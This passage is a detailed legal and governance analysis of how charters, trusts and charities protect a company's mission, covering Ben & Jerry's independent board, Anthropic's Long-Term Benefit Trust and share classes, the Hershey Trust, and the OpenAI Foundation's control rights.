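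Subsidiaries create another gap. A company can transfer assets to a wholly owned subsidiary without a shareholder vote unless its charter provides otherwise. Section 271 treats the subsidiary's assets as the parent's, but only while the parent owns the whole subsidiary. If the board sold a small stake in the subsidiary to an outsider, the subsidiary could perhaps sell the patent without the vote of the parent's shareholders that Section 271 would otherwise require.

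Creditors can take assets too. Stream TV's charter required its Class B shareholders to vote on any disposal of substantially all its "assets or intellectual property", according to the Delaware Supreme Court. Without holding that vote, its directors agreed to transfer assets the company had pledged to its lenders. The Court of Chancery allowed this because the company was insolvent. The Supreme Court reversed in 2022, holding that section 271 has no exception for insolvent companies (Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law*).

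Legislators partly undid that protection in 2023. A board can now hand over pledged assets without a shareholder vote if the assets are worth no more than the debt the transfer cancels. Charter clauses that took effect from August 2023 cover such transfers only if they do so expressly. A Class T clause should therefore list the key assets and require consent before the company, or anything it controls, sells, exclusively licenses or pledges them. It should also expressly cover transfers to lenders.

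### Moving the work elsewhere

The founder may not need the company's existing assets if she can develop its new medicines elsewhere. The Delaware Code lets a board give up the company's interest in specified business opportunities. If one of the trust's directors sides with her, the board could let a second company that she owns develop all new medicines. The researchers might follow her there. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but the company would have ageing products and few scientists.

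The charter can require Class T's consent before the board gives up opportunities or makes deals with the founder's other businesses. The founder can also promise not to compete, where the law enforces such promises. Neither measure can stop employees from leaving, so this route is the hardest to close.

### Contracts that bind the board

A company can also promise a shareholder that its directors will not use some of their powers. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that required its founder's consent before the board took various actions, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains. A pension fund that owned shares later sued, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several provisions because they took too much power away from the board. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme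 Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), the court acknowledged that the provisions would have survived if the company had put them in its charter.

The legislature responded the same year with section 122(18). It lets a company promise a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with someone's consent. The promise can also cover the directors' conduct. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the judges did not decide whether the provisions were lawful. The time for suing ran from 2014, so trustees who suspect that such a contract is invalid should challenge it quickly.

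The founder could sign one before the trust's directors take their seats. If the company had to get her consent before dismissing its chief executive, the trust's four directors could not replace the chief executive on their own, even though they could outvote her three directors on almost everything else.

Under section 122(18), a contract term is unenforceable against the company to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. The charter can therefore require Class T's consent for any agreement that restricts the board. This requirement must be explicit, because under the section a general clause giving the board authority to act does not invalidate such a contract. Trustees can use section 122(18) themselves, for example to secure a veto over licences or a right to see board papers.

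### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and committed it strongly to political causes. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement preserved an independent board to protect this social mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on the mission. They held no special share in Unilever itself.

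For two decades, any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the independent board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell 8 per cent in a week and by more than a fifth over six months, although an unpopular takeover bid in January 2022 also contributed.

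In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls in perpetuity. Unilever did not need to dismiss the independent directors or rewrite the merger agreement, because it could transfer the local rights without their support. The directors' decision had produced the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's sued, and the two sides settled that year. (Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, cite the case in arguing that investors should be able to remove such guardians.)

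Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of censoring statements about the war in Gaza. It later also accused Unilever of trying to suppress criticism of President Trump and of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said Stever had left voluntarily. Greenfield quit in protest in September 2025. At the end of that year, Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed group, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's.

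Anuradha Mittal, the independent board's chair, lost her position in December 2025. She has sued both companies for defamation, alleging they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). In June 2026 Cohen said Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future, while Magnum called Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026)).

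On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that, on his reading of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could sue on the company's behalf, even over who sat on the board. The directors could still challenge new eligibility rules for board members and sue in their own names over payments Unilever had allegedly missed, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

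Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may well defend the mission, but if the owner can choose the independent directors, it has less need to override them.

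The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation lost its funding in April 2025 and had to leave its office by 15 July 2026. The foundation planned to suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it won its legal challenge, which it expected to continue into 2027. Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026) reports that Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

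The founder's trust would have one clear advantage over these directors because it would be a shareholder with rights written into the charter, and its trustees could go to court themselves if the company violated them. But a Class T share whose only power was to elect directors would not have stopped an owner in Unilever's position from transferring the Israeli rights. The trustees would have needed a veto over licences and sales of the brand in any country, and enough money of their own to enforce it.

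## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would elect some of its directors and, within four years, most of them. The trust owns the company's only Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove those directors. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic gave its founders and employees new voting rights, some of which they can use against the trust.

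### Settlor, purpose and enforcement

Anthropic is the settlor because it created the trust and issued the share to it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as a way to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

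The trust has the same purpose as the company, according to Anthropic's 2023 announcement. The trustees must therefore see that the company balances its aims, but they have no duty to put safety first. This purpose could justify choosing either a director who favours rapid development or one who wants to stop it. An English court might have found the purpose too vague, but Delaware's rules are looser.

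Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped to design its legal form as the company's outside lawyers. "Common law" distinguishes it from a Delaware statutory trust, a type of business entity that registers with the state.

Under the 2023 design, Morley and colleagues explain, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. These parties have the most to lose if the trustees put the public ahead of profit, so they have good reason to sue trustees who neglect investors but much less reason to sue trustees who neglect everyone else. Although humanity is named in the trust's purpose, no one outside the company and its shareholders has a right to sue on humanity's behalf.

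Delaware's procedure for living settlors may also let Anthropic and the trustees rewrite the trust together, unless the trust document expressly excludes that procedure. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees. The main protection against a bad change would be the trustees' willingness to refuse.

### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in January, it said the trustees choose their colleagues in consultation with the company. Consultation gives the company a chance to argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, but not a veto.

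The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company noted when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026, so they do not profit from a rising share price. They can still benefit from good relations with the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

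There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee. But his successors now know that a trustee can become an executive within months. A ban on later employment would have prevented such a move.

The trust's membership has also moved away from AI safety. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Two of them, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute, left within a year. By October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained of the five. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees by then were Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank and joined in 2025. Anthropic explained Fontaine's appointment by citing the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks.

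Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who covers AI, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees do not need to be researchers to choose good directors, and Bernanke has run an institution whose independence politicians often resented. But trustees without technical knowledge depend more on what the company tells them about its models.

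### Three years to a majority

The 2023 plan increased the trust's share of the board in steps, based on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic could have given the trustees a majority at once, but neither the company nor its investors knew from experience how the trustees would behave.

The trustees filled their board seats slowly, starting in 2024 with Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in early 2026. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the board for the first time.

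*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by 7 October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant again, which ended the majority held by the trust's directors. The two founders on the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three seats. A vote could therefore tie at 3–3, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. He would have decided any question that divided the trust's directors from the other three.

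The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and they may have wanted to find the right person first. But when a trust's appointees hold a board majority by only one seat, the trust needs a replacement ready before one of them leaves if it is to keep that majority.

### Five classes of shares

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on the company's value, and the other three carry only votes.

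| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
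| F | A company that the founders own (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power. Class F does not reduce Class T's powers. But the founders now choose the three directors the trust does not, and they can decide almost any other shareholder vote on their own. A public shareholder cannot outvote them by buying more shares, because new Class A shares only split the same 49.9 per cent of the vote among more shares.

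The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mann, another co-founder, is not among them. The members decide by majority how to vote the share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

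Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how long the founders' control lasts. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, but they could give away 98 per cent and keep their say over the Class F share. The share disappears only once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While all seven are members, four must agree to use the share. If only three are left, two can cast 50.1 per cent of the votes, so power becomes more concentrated as founders leave.

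When Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary shareholders will then elect the directors the founders used to choose. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, but could also slow down the trust. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, so the trust would need a clear right in the charter to dismiss its own directors without cause.

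### The seat that employees can decide

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one of its four seats, that of the "designated" director, and the company's employees then vote on the choice. The committee can also send the question to the employees if the trust tries to remove this director without cause, that is, without alleging misconduct.

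The trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the same number as the founders. Suppose the trustees think the company is taking dangerous risks and want a new chief executive. The three directors they chose freely vote for the change, the founders' three vote against it, and the designated director casts the deciding vote. If she sides with the founders, the trustees cannot simply replace her, because the committee can object and the employees can keep her in place. The founders cannot remove her if she sides with the trust, but the committee could object when the trustees next nominate her.

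Mowshowitz probably has this in mind when he writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. He is right about a determined conflict over control of the board. The founders' Class F votes cannot elect or remove the trust's directors, so the founders also need the committee to object and the employees to agree.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on that committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts any "controlled company". According to KSL's Reuters report, Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board, and it used the exemption to give Amodei her place.

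A check of this kind has a reasonable purpose, because the trustees choose their own successors and any three of them could otherwise take over the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. Employees know the business well, and many joined because of its stated mission. If a future group of trustees were corrupt or foolish, the employees might be the best-informed people able to stop them.

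But employees also have a lot to lose. Their jobs depend on the managers the trust may want to replace, and many own shares that could fall if the company slowed down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's staff might judge a similar dispute differently, but they would face many of the same incentives.

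The rules on who may vote add to the problem. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a rival. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep competitors' staff from voting on its directors, but the rule also takes the vote away from an employee who leaves for another AI developer because she thinks Anthropic has become reckless.

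### Can anyone override the trust?

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic never presented the trust as unchangeable. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained board seats, and reports before the listing put it at 85 per cent.

Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe and the trust an experiment. It argued that people rarely get a new arrangement like this right the first time, so shareholders needed a way to correct it. As the trust gained power, the company would gain experience and have less need to experiment, while undoing the trust would do more harm. Anthropic's lawyers also saw the override as protection for investors, since someone who put a billion dollars into the company could otherwise lose it through the decisions of five people with no money at stake.

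Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

Critics had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same provision in 2024, when they argued that Anthropic had not shown that its trustees could do anything the shareholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the supermajority had to be or whether a few big investors could reach it together. Like a protector's veto, an override can also influence trustees without anyone using it.

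Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the company was courting investors while the trust's terms remained undisclosed. Four days later, more than three years after the trust began, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its S-1. The filing answered the complaint that the trust's terms had not been published.

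Before the listing, the company's charter did not contain the override. Loops found that the charter let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. The power to override the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement. Even if a charter protects the trust's share from every other shareholder, anyone who can rewrite the trust agreement can decide what the trustees may do with the share.

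It is not certain that the 85 per cent rule survived the listing. Suppose it did, and that it counts all general votes, including the founders' Class F share. The founders have 50.1 per cent, so they would need another 34.9 points from the 49.9 that belong to Class A:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70 per cent of the Class A votes.

The founders hold some of those Class A votes. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million shares, for a total of roughly 1.7 billion, or about a tenth of the company. Their share of the Class A vote is at least five percentage points higher, because Class A is only part of the company's stock. They would then need about two-thirds of the other holders' votes. That is a large share, but they could possibly win it if the trustees had become very unpopular with investors.

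Everyone other than the founders could together reach only 49.9 per cent, so a majority of the founders could block any attempt to remove the trust. If no majority of the founders agreed, Class F would follow the Class A votes, and removal would need 85 per cent of Class A.

Mowshowitz's reading suggests instead that the founders need the employees more than they need investors. If his description covers changes to the trust itself as well as the designated seat, four of the seven founders and enough employees might be able to override the trustees without the public shareholders' votes.

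Under either rule, outside investors cannot end the trust against the founders' wishes while Class F lasts. This answers part of the critics' original worry. Amazon and Google, which Zinner says own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, hold non-voting Class N shares, so they can no longer supply a large part of a shareholder supermajority. The founders' veto also weakens Fried and Reiter's case, because a failsafe that needs the founders' permission gives investors little protection from trustees the founders like.

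Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave, since no other holder would have comparable power. If an 85 per cent rule still applied, the founders' votes would no longer protect the trust. It would probably still be safe, because many shareholders in a listed company never vote, which makes 85 per cent of all votes very hard to collect.

Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its possible end. KSL's Reuters report quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit, but the trustees would no longer be there to choose directors who believed in those provisions.

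### Votes from charities

The S-1 exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies. A proxy lets one person vote shares that another owns. Rijo reports that these two let Dario Amodei vote the Anthropic shares of two charities. The charities keep the shares and their value but cannot take back the right to vote them.

The arrangement resembles Milliken Byrum's, in which a trust owned the shares and Byrum voted them. It also shows that an irrevocable arrangement can increase an insider's control. When Anthropic issued a share to the trust, it passed power to people outside the company. The proxies instead move votes from outside owners to the chief executive, and the charities cannot revoke them.

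For now the proxies make little difference to most shareholder votes, because the founders already win them with Class F. They matter more when the founders are divided, because Class F then follows the Class A result. A block of Class A votes then counts directly and also affects the founders' share of the vote. If the charities hold Class A stock, Amodei would have those extra votes in disputes where he had failed to persuade most of his co-founders. The proxies could also outlast Class F, which ends when enough founders leave. A charity that wanted to support the trustees against management could not use its votes to do so.

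Anthropic's much larger charitable plan does not raise this problem. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg notes that these are Class N shares, which carry no votes. The fund is separate from the trust and gives the trustees no money of their own.

### How the trustees have used their power

The trustees' best-documented use of power is choosing directors. According to KSL's Reuters report, two of the directors they chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director. Any questions the committee raises about a risky release would therefore come from directors the trust selected.

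According to Kahn, the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. The 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. Such advice may have changed some decisions, but outsiders cannot tell, because the conversations are private and the company does not publish disagreements.

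There is no publicly known case of the trustees removing a director, or of the directors they chose outvoting the founders. The trust may have worked, with its directors winning arguments before anyone needed to vote, or the trustees may never have seriously opposed the company. The public record would be the same in either case, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the trustees' power would hold up against resistance.

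The trust has less formal power than some descriptions suggest, such as Bilanz's statement that it can block important decisions. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. In the 2023 design, Class T stock carried a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but the trustees could stop such an action only through their directors.

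The need for money may limit those directors more than any rule in the charter. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. The company expects to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale, which would cover that first year. After that, it will need very large revenues or more outside money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

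Suppose the trust's four directors decided to delay a dangerous model for a year. They could outvote the founders' three directors, and the public shareholders could do nothing about it. But the company would still have to pay for computing power, and the delay could cost it the revenue it needed to do so.

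## The OpenAI Foundation and the supervision of charities

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also lets an outside body choose its directors, in this case a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. State attorneys general supervise the Foundation on the public's behalf, whereas Anthropic's trust relies on the company and its shareholders to enforce it. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped OpenAI from ending the charity's control of its business, but they accepted a restructuring that took away some of the charity's rights.

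### How a gift to charity becomes permanent

An American charity can be a trust or a nonprofit corporation, which has directors but no shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation. In either form, the people who run the charity must use everything it owns for its purpose. If the charity closes, whatever remains goes to another charity, and if its purpose fails, a court can use cy-près to choose a similar purpose. Lawyers call this restriction on a charity's assets an asset lock.

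A charity's insiders, such as its founders and directors, may draw reasonable pay but may not share in its profits. A charity that breaks this rule can lose its federal tax exemption. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and nonprofit groups, points out that OpenAI's founding document also rules out "the private gain of any person".

The lock protects the value of what a charity owns, so the charity can usually sell an asset for a fair price. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit business, and two new foundations received more than $3 billion. The money stayed charitable, but a charity no longer ran the insurer. In San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a coalition sought a similar result at OpenAI, with the assets going to independent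 nonprofits.

Enforcing a charity's purpose is the attorney general's job, and donors ordinarily have no standing to do it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including charities from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore has two supervisors, but an attorney general can leave a badly run charity alone for years, as happened with the Bishop Estate in Hawaii.

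### The Hershey Trust

An attorney general can also stop trustees from making a change. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine created a trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans, and he later gave it most of his fortune. By 2002 the trust held about 31 per cent of Hershey Foods' shares and 77 per cent of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth depended on this one company, so the trustees decided to sell control and diversify. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for the company.

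Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the town's jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it could harm the community as well as the school. A judge issued a temporary injunction that September, and the trustees then voted to reject Wrigley's offer. Pennsylvania soon passed a law that makes trustees in this position notify the attorney general before they give up voting control, so that the office can take the matter to court.

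Fisher kept control where Milton Hershey had put it, but this may have left less money for the schoolchildren. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share prices that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. Prudent trustees also normally want to diversify their investments. Unlike the town's residents, the children who were the trust's beneficiaries could not vote for governor.

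### OpenAI's charity and its business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors and employees could share in the subsidiary's profits up to a cap. The charity itself could not have offered them this because of the ban on insiders' profits. The nonprofit managed the business and had a right to all profits above the cap. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

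On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, and the investors had no vote. But nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as Gioino recounts. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

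This episode didn't change the nonprofit's formal rights. The asset lock covered its property, but that property would have been worth much less if the staff had left. Jesse Fried argues that the directors harmed their own cause, since Altman stayed while leading safety researchers later departed. The episode shows that an attorney general's protection is of little use in a crisis that lasts less than a week. It doesn't prove that a charity can never dismiss a popular chief executive, because the directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves better.

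In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and spend its money on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, after news of the plan came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

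The main dispute was whether the nonprofit could sell its control. If control was only an asset, a large enough stake could make up for losing it, as the money did at Blue Cross. Not For Private Gain argued that control over how OpenAI developed AGI was so important to the charity's purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duties. The judge in the Barnes case decided a similar question about a building. No court ruled on the argument about OpenAI, because the company announced in May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

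OpenAI still wanted a conventional company that could issue ordinary shares. Its lawyers sent Bonta a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) ten days after the reversal, accusing opponents of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. Not For Private Gain objected that under the new plan the company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first unless its charter said so. The final terms, which took effect on 28 October 2025, met this objection only on safety and security issues.

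The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Managed it | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Must the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
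| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over directors and safety |
| Profits above the cap | All go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2 per cent | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |

### The Foundation's present rights

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. (The tax rule that penalises foundations for owning more than 20 per cent of a company applies to private foundations, a category that does not include OpenAI's.)

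The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the stake at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. The warrant could make the Foundation richer, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution.

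The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on the 26 per cent. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta and OpenAI, says that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors and that it can remove them. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, elects only a majority. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors, and to make changes that single out the Class N holder for harm, including through a merger. These clauses close many of the gaps left by a right to elect directors alone.

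Other shareholders' only power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, the others need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90 per cent of their votes. The Foundation chooses the replacement for any director they remove.

Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warns investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. The sale would end its financial interest in the company's success, which might make it a more independent guardian, but the Foundation would also lose the votes that protect its directors from removal.

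The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can order precautions and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. On these questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes safety decisions from business decisions, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions the committee can veto.

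### Who can release OpenAI from its promises

The memorandum has no end date, and only OpenAI and California's attorney general together can terminate it. But it does not require the Foundation to keep control. The Foundation's rights last "so long as the NFP [nonprofit] holds Class N Common Stock", and its board may decide to give up that stock.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move out of California. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but he kept all his other legal powers. He could ask a court to stop a change that breached the directors' duties, though three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case against a company of this size.

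Directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and the Foundation would have to approve a change to that rule. The notice clause does not mention the rule, but Delaware's attorney general would probably hear of a change in advance because OpenAI promised her notice of significant changes in governance.

Most of the protection therefore depends on the Foundation's directors and the attorneys general. If both want to loosen the terms, no investor, employee or member of the public has a clear right to stop them.

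### One set of directors on two boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

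OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that when the Foundation decides whether to remove the company's directors, nine of the 11 people voting are company directors themselves. If those nine agreed to give up the Class N shares, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not outvote them. OpenAI promised annual training to remind the nine of their duties to the mission, but the training would not reduce the overlap.

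Some directors also have outside interests. Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. One of these companies, the chip maker Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Such deals may be good for OpenAI, and a for-profit company can lawfully trade with firms its directors have invested in if it handles the conflict properly. But the charity's supervisors have less control over these deals now that the business is a separate company.

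Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen overstated the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board tried to in November 2023, and Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's later testimony that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay model releases. Other releases slipped because the committee wanted more information. Kolter said nobody had resisted. It is hard to say how much these requests hurt the company without knowing which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

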